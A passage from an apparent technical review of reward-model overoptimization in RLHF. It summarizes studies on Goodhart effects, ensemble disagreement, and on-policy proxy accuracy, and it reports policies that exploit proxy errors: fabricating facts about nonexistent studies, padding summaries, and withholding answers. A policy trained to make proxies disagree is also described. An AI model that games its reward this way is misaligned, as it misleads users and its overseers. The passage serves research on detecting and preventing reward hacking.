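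A finding that the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore useful only to someone using the same optimizer on a similar task. A developer who tunes best-of-n and then switches to PPO can't reuse the same KL limit. The proxy score at which quality peaked is a better guide, but it also needs to be checked against gold labels.

### Noise in the proxy and answers it hasn't seen

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues link their two coefficients to two versions of it.

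In the regressional version, the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. Selecting answers with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normal, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold score. If the noise has as much variance as quality, half of every gain is illusory. But the fraction is always positive, so the gold score can't decline. The best-of-n example in the discussion of range restriction shows the same thing: with a correlation of 0.7, the gold score is about 0.9d at every n from 4 to 1,000, which corresponds to a β of almost zero. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to this kind of noise.

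That gap depends on the scale of the proxy scores as well as on noise. In the simple model, multiplying every proxy score by the fraction above would eliminate it. The team had already rescaled its proxies to correct their overconfidence, which has a similar effect.

In the extremal version, optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which the relation between proxy and gold scores no longer holds. For instance, longer answers might be better among the training examples, so the proxy learns to favor length even past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline and accounts for β. It would also explain why β is smaller for larger proxies, which probably generalize better.

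An artificial experiment by Khalaf and colleagues shows that even a small unreliable region can mislead best-of-n selection. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the gold score everywhere except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold score. If the top 5% is unreliable, a random answer usually falls outside it, but the highest-scoring of 50 answers falls inside it 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). From about n = 50 onward, selecting less aggressively could improve the average gold score by 10%. Pairwise accuracy on the starting policy's answers would barely reveal the problem, since both answers fall in the top 5% in only 1 pair out of 400.

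Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether independent noise can cause the decline depends on the tails of the error distribution. When errors are independent of quality and extreme ones are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. When extreme errors are more common, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying close to the starting policy and being no better than it. The team used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 answers from a Llama model, and the scores were roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. This favors the extremal explanation, though the test used different reward models from those of Gao and colleagues and measured the tails of the scores, not the errors.

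Two other versions of Goodhart's law matter less in these experiments. The proxy may reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, which would look much like noise here. A policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

### How much optimization a given amount of data supports

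Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the best possible gain in gold score grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Once the policy has moved a certain distance from its starting point, optimizing it further doesn't help without more data. Adding data also stops helping past a certain amount, unless the policy is optimized further.

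Their argument uses a simplified model with a large set of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Two separate limits then apply.

The first comes from the KL budget. The starting policy's choices are independent of the gold scores, so the limit given earlier for normally distributed rewards applies, and a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K). (The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and this bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ.) *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* already proved a limit of this kind for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

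The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable response that appears in the data. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and a slightly more careful calculation gives

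gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A policy can come within a constant factor of the limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking of those responses. The policy then picks the best of a random group of suitable responses, with the group size set by the KL budget. Noisy labels only make the constant worse.

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, roughly as log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.69 nats, and adding 10 nats takes 22,000 times as many comparisons. If p were 0.01, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would less than double the data limit on the gain, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

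The independence assumption is a serious simplification. Under it, a reward model learns nothing from a comparison about similar responses, yet reward models are trained to generalize to responses they haven't seen. The experiments used different prompts for training and testing. The theory therefore suggests which curve to try, but it doesn't explain how a real reward model comes to follow it.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

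Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama 3.3 and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The gold model compared these answers in 300 separate pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from only two prompts, so larger training sets always covered more prompts.

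For testing, the team drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. It ran best-of-n for many values of n up to 8,192, or 8 nats, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any n. It then fitted a + b × f(M) to these peaks for four choices of f. For some of the settings, the table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve explains. "Tilting" reweights the 8,192 answers by their proxy scores to imitate ideal reinforcement learning.

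| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Although the noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, the results clearly rule out a peak that grows in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. Over this range, √log M runs only from 2.5 to 3.5 and is almost a straight line in log M, so both curves fit well. Statistical tests found no clear difference between them for the smallest proxy, but √log M did better in the tests for the two larger proxies with clean labels. With either curve, each doubling of the data adds only a small, roughly constant amount to the peak.

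These fits don't show whether the gold score declines after its peak or levels off, because they use only the highest score for each proxy. The paper also plots complete gold and proxy curves for four amounts of data, but it doesn't draw a conclusion from them about a decline. The theory predicts a plateau. Its proxy gives each response its expected gold score given the labels, so any policy's average proxy score equals its average gold score, and extra optimization doesn't help but does no harm. A real proxy can be wrong in a consistent direction, which produces the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

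The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the KL distance at which it occurs, so the advice to let the KL budget grow with log M rests on theory and still needs a direct test. Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 answers instead of training policies. Reweighting that many answers can't move a policy by more than 9 nats, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs moved policies by tens of nats.

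## Reward models trained alike that come to disagree

Human labels and gold models both require a judge that developers trust more than the proxy. For a cheaper check without such a judge, developers train several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and see whether the models still rank the policy's answers alike. If two models rank a pair in opposite ways, one of them is wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this kind of agreement falls during reinforcement learning. They also found that some policies exploited errors shared by every model, which comparing the models couldn't reveal.

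### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

A reward model usually starts as a general language model, pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on preference pairs. Each stage has its own random seed. The fine-tuning seed typically sets the order of the preference pairs. The pretraining seed sets the model's initial weights and the sample of text it is trained on, so it affects what the model learns about language before fine-tuning.

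Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so most teams vary only the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google instead pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. One task used the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's study, and another used Anthropic's base helpfulness comparisons. In the third, the models judged whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

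The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one over another. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Even smaller differences in training can make reward models disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten small scoring layers on top of one shared language model gave different scores to the same answers.

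The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so two models can rank answers identically and still give them different scores. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

### Best-of-n selection reveals disagreement that was already there

The team used one reward model to pick the best of n answers and the others to score it. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, with rises measured relative to a single random summary.

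| | n = 2 (0.2 nats) | n = 16 (1.8 nats) | n = 64 (3.2 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the selecting model's own score | 0.64 | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| Rise according to models with the same pretraining | 0.57 | 1.58 | 1.96 |
| Rise according to models with different pretraining | 0.49 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| Same top choice, same pretraining | 86% | 57% | 43% |
| Same top choice, different pretraining | 78% | 40% | 26% |

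Reward models with different pretraining from the selecting model score the chosen summary as a smaller improvement than the selecting model does, and the gap grows from 0.15 points at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64. Eisenstein and colleagues take this growth as evidence that reward models diverge on unfamiliar answers. But the improvement measured by the other models stays at 76% of the selecting model's at every n.

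The range-restriction formulas predict this share. With n = 2, choosing the same summary means ranking the pair alike, so two models with different pretraining agree on 78% of pairs from the starting policy, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.77 between their scores. If the scores are jointly normal and equally spread out, selecting on one model's score should raise the other's by 77% as much. For models with the same pretraining, the predicted share is 90%, and the actual share at n = 64 is 89%. The models' disagreement about ordinary pairs therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap. For the other model sizes and the helpfulness task, the share confirmed by models with different pretraining fell by less than 4 percentage points between n = 2 and the largest n.

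These results cover only about 3 nats. Best-of-n can also choose only among answers the starting policy already generates, whereas reinforcement learning can produce new kinds of answers.

### Reinforcement learning and a larger reference model

Every 2,000 steps during reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the team sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell further when the KL penalty was weak. It was lower for pairs of models with different pretraining. But all five summaries came from the same checkpoint, so the correlation could have fallen just because the summaries became more alike.

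To check whether the policies had actually become worse, the team fine-tuned a larger model, T5-XXL, on the same preference data and used it as a reference. This model reached 79.5% accuracy on held-out Reddit pairs and 71.5% on helpfulness. The table shows the average score it gave to helpfulness policies trained with three strengths of KL penalty. An ensemble here is five reward models whose scores the team averaged.

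| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 220-million-parameter model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble of that size, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble of that size, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| One 3-billion-parameter model | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.32 |
| Ensemble of that size, same pretraining | 1.65 | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| Ensemble of that size, different pretraining | 1.72 | 2.20 | 2.55 |

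With the small reward models, weakening the penalty eventually lowered the reference score. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds protected the policy against this much better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, presumably because their members shared fewer errors. With the large reward models, quality was still rising at β = 0.025, and ensembles made less difference.

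The reference model, T5-XXL, was trained on the same labels as the models it was used to check, so it may have shared their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on these preferences, to choose between each policy's answers and the starting policy's. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's. Eisenstein and colleagues raise a similar objection to Anthropic's two-model test, in which the reward models were trained on different comparisons but shared their pretraining data.

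### Errors that every model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for behaviors that the policies had learned during reinforcement learning despite the use of ensembles. On the helpfulness task, about half of the answers had turned into lists, both with the ensemble of differently pretrained reward models and with three of its five members used alone. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models must have learned to favor lists indirectly.

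On Reddit summaries, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied passages about twice as long from the posts. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the policy went far beyond anything in the preference data. Training for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong but makes them less useful. All five reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, and ensembles helped little on that task.

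Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well when answers similar to the training data are close in quality, but underestimate it for answers far from that data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Ensembles in the gold model setup

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reached a more optimistic conclusion with simulated labels. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the team trained five proxy reward models on identical data with different fine-tuning seeds. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Most experiments used 44-million-parameter proxies and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

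The team compared three ways of combining the five scores: their average, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and

score = average − w × variance

which it calls uncertainty-weighted optimization. Suppose that four proxies give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The average is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the variance is 4, so with w = 0.5 the weighted score is 1. If all five give another answer 2.5 points, averaging favors the first answer, while both conservative rules favor the second.

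With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence, all three rules beat single proxies, raising the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under either conservative rule, but it did under averaging when the labels were noisy. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced the decline without eliminating it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated the remaining decline without noticeably lowering the final gold score, and with noisy labels the score then stayed close to its best for 10,000 steps. Single proxies needed a penalty of 0.2, which did lower it noticeably.

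The variance among the five proxies rose during PPO. When the policy trained on their average, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under uncertainty-weighted optimization, it rose only a little with clean labels and by about 20% with noisy ones. The paper doesn't test whether the variance rose before the gold score fell, so these results don't establish it as an early warning. The level of variance is also hard to interpret, because with noisy labels it was already much higher before the policy had changed. And when the reward includes a penalty for variance, the policy learns to avoid disagreement, so low variance is no longer independent evidence that the scores are right.

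Ensembles may have done better here than at Google because the labels contained a different type of error. Randomly reversed labels don't favor any particular kind of answer, so they tend to cause different mistakes in each proxy, and combining the scores cancels many of them. People's errors can be systematic, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same error.

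### Why agreement can't certify accuracy

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much disagreement can reveal. Suppose that each of J models scores an answer as its true quality plus a shared error c plus the model's own independent error u. Then

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

The first formula leaves out shared error, so reward models can disagree less even when their average score is less accurate. For example, if four models each have an error variance of 1 and share none of it, disagreement is 0.75 and the average score has an error variance of 0.25. If 90% of the variance is shared, disagreement drops to 0.075, but the error variance of the average rises to 0.925.

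If every reward model gives lists 3 extra points, lists may really be 3 points better, or every model may overrate them by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer key, can show which is true, however much the scores are analyzed.

The Google results show that agreement between reward models can be a misleading measure of their accuracy. If the models' errors were independent, the correlation between two equally good models would be the square of each one's correlation with true quality. The correlation of 0.77 between models with different pretraining would then mean that each ranks 84% of pairs correctly, while the correlation of 0.90 between models with the same pretraining would imply 90%. The same reward model therefore appears more accurate when compared with one that shares its pretraining, and both estimates are too high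 if the models tend to make the same errors.

Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four real reward models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. By their formula, this implies an average error correlation of about 0.56, and averaging any number of similar models would reduce error no more than averaging 1.8 independent ones. But they measured error against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by all the reward models, so 1.5 may be too low. Learned judges can be poor references. For example, the rank correlation between two judges from different model families was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

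### Comparing uncertainty with true error

Some methods assume that uncertainty is linked to error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, assumes that a function of uncertainty bounds the reward's error. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested the link with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and two 8-billion-parameter proxies that differed only in their seeds. The proxies' disagreement barely correlated with the gold score on the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but had a strong negative correlation with it on answers from a policy trained to make the proxies disagree (−0.70).

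The second figure probably overstates how useful disagreement would be in an ordinary run. The team trained that policy to write answers that one proxy scored high and the other low, so the correlation partly reflects the second proxy's ability to recognize bad answers. Ordinary overoptimization produced much milder failures. When the team trained a policy against one proxy for three times the optimal duration, only 1.3% of test prompts led to an answer that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored about two standard deviations below average. The figure was 100% for the policy trained to cause disagreement.

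An ensemble's uncertainty can also fail to rise on unfamiliar text. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models from the same Llama model. The ensemble was about as uncertain on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. This may be appropriate, because a model can judge unfamiliar text correctly. On a standard benchmark, the ensemble's average score picked the better answer in 96% of both chat and reasoning pairs. On a set of difficult chat pairs, it did so in only 50%, which shows that difficulty can affect accuracy more than subject does.

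In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked uncertainty and error while training a 14-billion-parameter policy on math problems against three smaller reward models, regularly checking its answers against a key. They did this from three starting policies, which earlier training had kept close to the original model to different degrees. Average uncertainty in the three runs was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and the accumulated gap between proxy and true reward was 31, 43 and 146. The paper describes the correlation between uncertainty and the gap within each run only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

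This is weak evidence, because three runs would line up in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The gap is also an unstable measure, because Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by its value at the start of training. In one run the gap reached −3 million, which suggests they divided by a number close to zero. They interpret negative gaps as the proxy overestimating performance, although by their own definition a negative gap means the opposite. Plotting the uncertainty beside the share of correct answers at each check would have tested more directly whether disagreement rises before quality falls.

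## Accuracy measured on the current policy's own samples

Disagreement between proxies is only indirect evidence about accuracy. Researchers can measure accuracy directly by repeatedly drawing pairs of answers from the current policy during training and counting how often the proxy and the gold labels rank them the same way. Few have published the resulting curves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) includes the most detailed ones for language models. In its main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter proxy's agreement with a gold model fell toward 50%. However, training methods that kept the proxy more accurate didn't always produce better policies.

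### Why a fixed test set can't show the decline

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama define accuracy on the current policy in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is the within-policy agreement between the proxy r and the gold model g, written as a probability:

accuracy(π) = P( [r(a) > r(b)] = [g(a) > g(b)] )

Here a and b are two answers from the policy π to the same prompt, so the pairs change as the policy does.

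A frozen reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't change. *Cooper* (2025) keeps updating the reward model during training and reports nearly constant accuracy on a fixed benchmark, at about 89.7% with fluctuations of less than half a point. This shows that the updates did not reduce accuracy on that benchmark, but it doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest answers.

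### A toy problem with about 54 peaks

Ackermann and colleagues first study a problem simple enough to draw. There is only one prompt, and each "answer" is a point (x, y) in a square that runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in both directions. The true reward is

|distance from the center − 0.7| + sin(4πx) + sin(6πy)

The sine waves complete six cycles in one direction and nine in the other, giving the surface about 54 peaks. The reward model is a neural network with four hidden units, each contributing one smooth step, so it can only roughly approximate this surface.

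The starting policy samples points from a normal distribution around the center. The reward model learns from pairs of these points and ranks them well. PPO then moves the policy toward points with high proxy scores, where the reward model approximates the true reward less well. Accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward rises at first and then falls. After 200,000 samples, a new network of the same size is fitted to the old comparisons, with more weight on points that the current policy favors. It is more accurate near the current policy. Harder pairs alone can't explain the drop, because they would be just as hard for the new network.

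A short calculation shows how accuracy is connected to the true reward here. Suppose that the policy has narrowed to a small round patch, where both the proxy and the true reward are nearly flat slopes. If their uphill directions differ by an angle θ, then

accuracy = 1 − θ/180°

Accuracy is 67% at an angle of 60° and 50% at 90°. Moving the patch up the proxy's slope raises the true reward if the angle is below 90° and lowers it if the angle is larger. The true reward therefore starts to fall just as accuracy drops below chance, which matches the covariance condition for the gold peak. Shrinking the patch further doesn't change these results, because they depend only on the angle.

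### Why more labels on old answers may not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that the decline would occur even with unlimited data. Write L(π, r) for the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model r on pairs from the policy π. With unlimited labels for the starting policy π₀, training finds the model r₀ that has the lowest L(π₀, r) among all those the network can represent. For a later policy π, some model r* has the lowest L(π, r). By definition,

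L(π, r₀) ≥ L(π, r*)

In general, the two sides are equal only while the policy is at its starting point. The exception is when the network can represent the true reward exactly and the starting policy produces every kind of answer at least occasionally, because the true reward is then the best fit for both policies.

For example, suppose that quality depends on a single feature x and equals −(x − 5)², while the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the starting policy produces answers with x between 1 and 4, the best line slopes upward and ranks every pair correctly. If the policy later moves to values between 6 and 9, the same line ranks every pair incorrectly. More labels on the original answers wouldn't change the direction of the line. A reward model that could fit a parabola would have learned from the original answers that quality peaks at x = 5.

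The inequality doesn't show how large the difference is or how fast it grows, and it concerns loss, so accuracy might change less. It is also unclear how far it applies to large reward models. In the paper's language experiments, the gold model has 8 billion parameters and most of the proxies have between 1 and 3 billion, so the proxies probably can't represent it exactly. But with limited data, even a proxy that could represent the gold model would make mistakes on answers that the starting policy rarely writes. The argument is a reason to label new answers instead of more old ones, but it doesn't show how much of a measured decline comes from the network's limited capacity.

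*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives no accuracy figures for language model checkpoints. As evidence that the lost accuracy matters, it reports that retraining the proxy on reweighted comparisons raised a 1-billion-parameter summarization policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6%. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. In a single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model.

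The cause of the remaining third is uncertain. To keep the weights stable, the team flattened them so much that a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy still counted about 90% as much as before. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Some of the benefit may come simply from replacing a proxy whose particular errors the policy had learned to exploit.

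### Accuracy during language model training

Ono and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, measured accuracy on language models every 50 training steps. They used the Reddit summarization task, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of summaries from the starting policy. The policy and the proxy were the same size, either 1 billion parameters (built on Pythia) or 1.5 billion (built on Qwen2.5). The optimizer was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation.

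With the Pythia models, accuracy fell toward 50% as the KL distance grew. The gold score peaked at a KL distance of about 100 nats and then fell sharply, while the proxy score kept rising. The policy's win rate against the reference summaries, judged by the gold model, rose from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% after 2,000 steps.

Averaged over the whole run, accuracy was only 52.9%. If it never fell below chance, fewer than one in five measurements could have reached 65%. The proxy's accuracy must have been close to chance for most of the run, so the decline probably came early.

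The Qwen proxy's accuracy averaged 65.8%, and its policy's win rate rose from 27.3% to 66.9%. Better models may explain some of this difference, but the Qwen run also lasted 500 steps instead of 2,000 and used a KL penalty ten times as strong.

For an idealized optimizer, agreement should fall to 50% at the gold peak and then drop below 50%. In the Pythia run, the gold score collapsed, but accuracy approached chance without falling far below it. One possible reason is that all of the policy's answers share a flaw, which can't be detected by comparing them with each other. For example, the final policy's summary of a post about dating is a string of fragments separated by slashes, and this format could easily spread to every answer. Another possible reason is that optimizing against a proxy that ranks answers almost at random changes the policy in ways unrelated to quality, and most such changes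 make a readable summary worse.

Ono and colleagues didn't compare pairs with equal score margins, so harder pairs may account for some of the drop. They also counted how often the proxy and the gold model disagreed about whether an answer was above or below its group's average. That judgment determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. These disagreements also became more frequent during training, but close scores affect this measure too, because answers near the average are the easiest to misclassify.

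Proxies with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters started with similar accuracy, but the smaller one's accuracy fell much faster. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that gains erode more slowly with larger proxies. But the larger proxy also trained a larger policy, with half the KL penalty and a different gold model, GPT-4.1 Nano, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proxy size.

Increasing the preference data from 116,000 to 2.3 million pairs also raised average accuracy during training, from 52.9% to 59.8% with Pythia and from 65.8% to 69.5% with Qwen. The team chose a new KL penalty for each amount of data, so the higher accuracy may not be due to the data alone.

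### When higher accuracy comes with a worse policy

The team's training method, SignCert-PO, keeps accuracy higher by giving less weight to answers whose reward would cross their group's average after a small change to the reward model's last layer. A setting, q, determines what share of answers the method treats as so doubtful that it reverses their effect on training. The table shows accuracy averaged over training and the final win rate, both in percent.

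| Training method | Pythia: accuracy | Pythia: win rate | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 52.9 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.1 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 67.1 | 66.0 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.25 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 69.2 | 64.1 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.4 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 60.1 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.5 | 64.6 | 53.4 | 71.7 | 53.6 |

With Pythia, the smallest setting raised average accuracy by almost 8 points without improving the final policy. The proxy may have been accurate for much of this run but pushed the policy in the wrong direction after a late collapse in accuracy, which an average can obscure. With Qwen, every increase in accuracy came with a lower win rate. The proxy was already fairly reliable there, and the extra caution mostly kept the policy from improving.

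If the policy never changed, the proxy's accuracy would stay at its initial level and the policy would not improve, so a flat accuracy curve may reflect weak optimization instead of a robust reward model. Plotting accuracy against KL distance partly solves this. Ono and colleagues found that their method kept the Pythia proxy more accurate than Dr.GRPO did at the same distance, with accuracy around 60% even late in training. But two policies at the same distance may have changed in different ways, and one may also write more varied answers, which are easier to rank.

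The benefit of higher accuracy also depends on when training stops. At the end of the Pythia runs, the best SignCert-PO setting led Dr.GRPO by 39 percentage points. At each method's best checkpoint, the lead was only about 6 points (62.1% against 55.8%). A developer with enough gold labels to stop Dr.GRPO near its best checkpoint would have avoided most of the decline.

### How the score gap opens during a run

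Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tracked average scores instead of pairwise accuracy. Every 10 steps of a 600-step run, they scored the policy's answers to 500 prompts with the proxy and with two gold models, whose scores they averaged. They put all scores on a common scale and calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (rise in gold score) / (rise in proxy score)

If the proxy score has risen by 2 points and the gold score by 1.5, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gold gain is 0.25. In the run the team describes most fully, this share was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so almost all of the later proxy gain was unmatched.

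This measure is useful because selecting answers by proxy score doesn't by itself increase the unsupported share. In the best-of-n example with a correlation of 0.7, the share stays at 0.3 for every n. The increase from 0.07 to 0.39 therefore suggests that the relation between the two scores changed as the policy moved. Those figures come from a single seed, but the final shares for all four combinations of policy and proxy, averaged over three seeds, were also large, between 0.41 and 0.66.

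Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In a run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. Even the larger drop is far smaller than the collapse in the Pythia run.

The gold score stayed level despite large changes in the policies' behavior. One proxy gave higher scores to answers with confident details. Policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, although the starting policies already did so in 83% and 95%. The other proxy gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

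The gold models gave much lower scores to answers that accepted a wrong suggestion from the user, but neither proxy penalized these answers. Even so, the policies didn't become noticeably more likely to accept such suggestions. Reinforcement learning makes an error more common when the proxy rewards it, but there is no particular reason to expect this when the proxy only fails to penalize it. Two proxies that make equally many mistakes at the start can therefore lose accuracy at different rates.

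### How the gap changes over repeated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulated four rounds of retraining the proxy on new labels. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the proxies 70 million. In each round, the gold model labeled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and PPO then ran for 6,000 steps. The team checked the scores on 2,000 other prompts every 300 steps.

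The gap between the average proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. The best results came from training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original state. By the fourth round, that proxy had four times as much data as the first, but this can't fully explain the improvement, because proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first.

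The paper also compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy statistic. In every round the mismatch shrank at first and grew again at high KL distances, most rapidly in the first round. The paper links the turning point to the proxy's training data, since the mismatch grew after the policy's answers had come close to those in the data and then moved away from them. A proxy trained on a later policy's answers may therefore be most reliable some distance from the starting policy, and its reliability would begin to decline later.

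However, the statistic doesn't measure agreement on pairs. If the gold model gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 points and the proxy gives them 3, 2 and 1, the scores have the same distribution even though the proxy ranks every pair in the wrong order. The narrower gap in average scores is better evidence that the proxies improved, but it could also miss wrongly ranked pairs.

Better proxies didn't always improve a policy that had already degraded. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The paper's explanation is that long optimization had made the answers too uniform. An accurate proxy can do little to improve a policy that no longer produces better answers to reward.

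### Human judgments of the policy's answers

All of these curves rely on learned gold models. An earlier paper, *It Takes Two* (2024), reported that reward models' scores for a policy's responses conflicted with human preferences 35% of the time. It gives this mismatch as a reason why improving the policy and the reward model separately eventually stopped improving RLHF results.

A 35% mismatch means 65% agreement, and the labelers in OpenAI's summarization study agreed with each other only 72% of the time. Noisy labels could therefore account for much of the mismatch, although the two studies used different data. The reward models often disagreed with people on the policy's answers, but without a matching measurement from before optimization, we can't tell whether they had become less accurate.

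Reinforcement learning can make answers easier to judge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared how people and several language models judged the correctness of a policy's answers to factual questions, using 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. Most of the models agreed with people more often on the later answers, and the model that judged answers during training agreed with people on 95% of them. The paper suggests that the trained policy gave more definite answers, which are easier to check. With only 100 answers per stage, a rise of a few points could be due to chance. Judging whether an answer is correct is also a different task from predicting which of two summaries people will prefer.

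## Whether accuracy before training predicts the outcome

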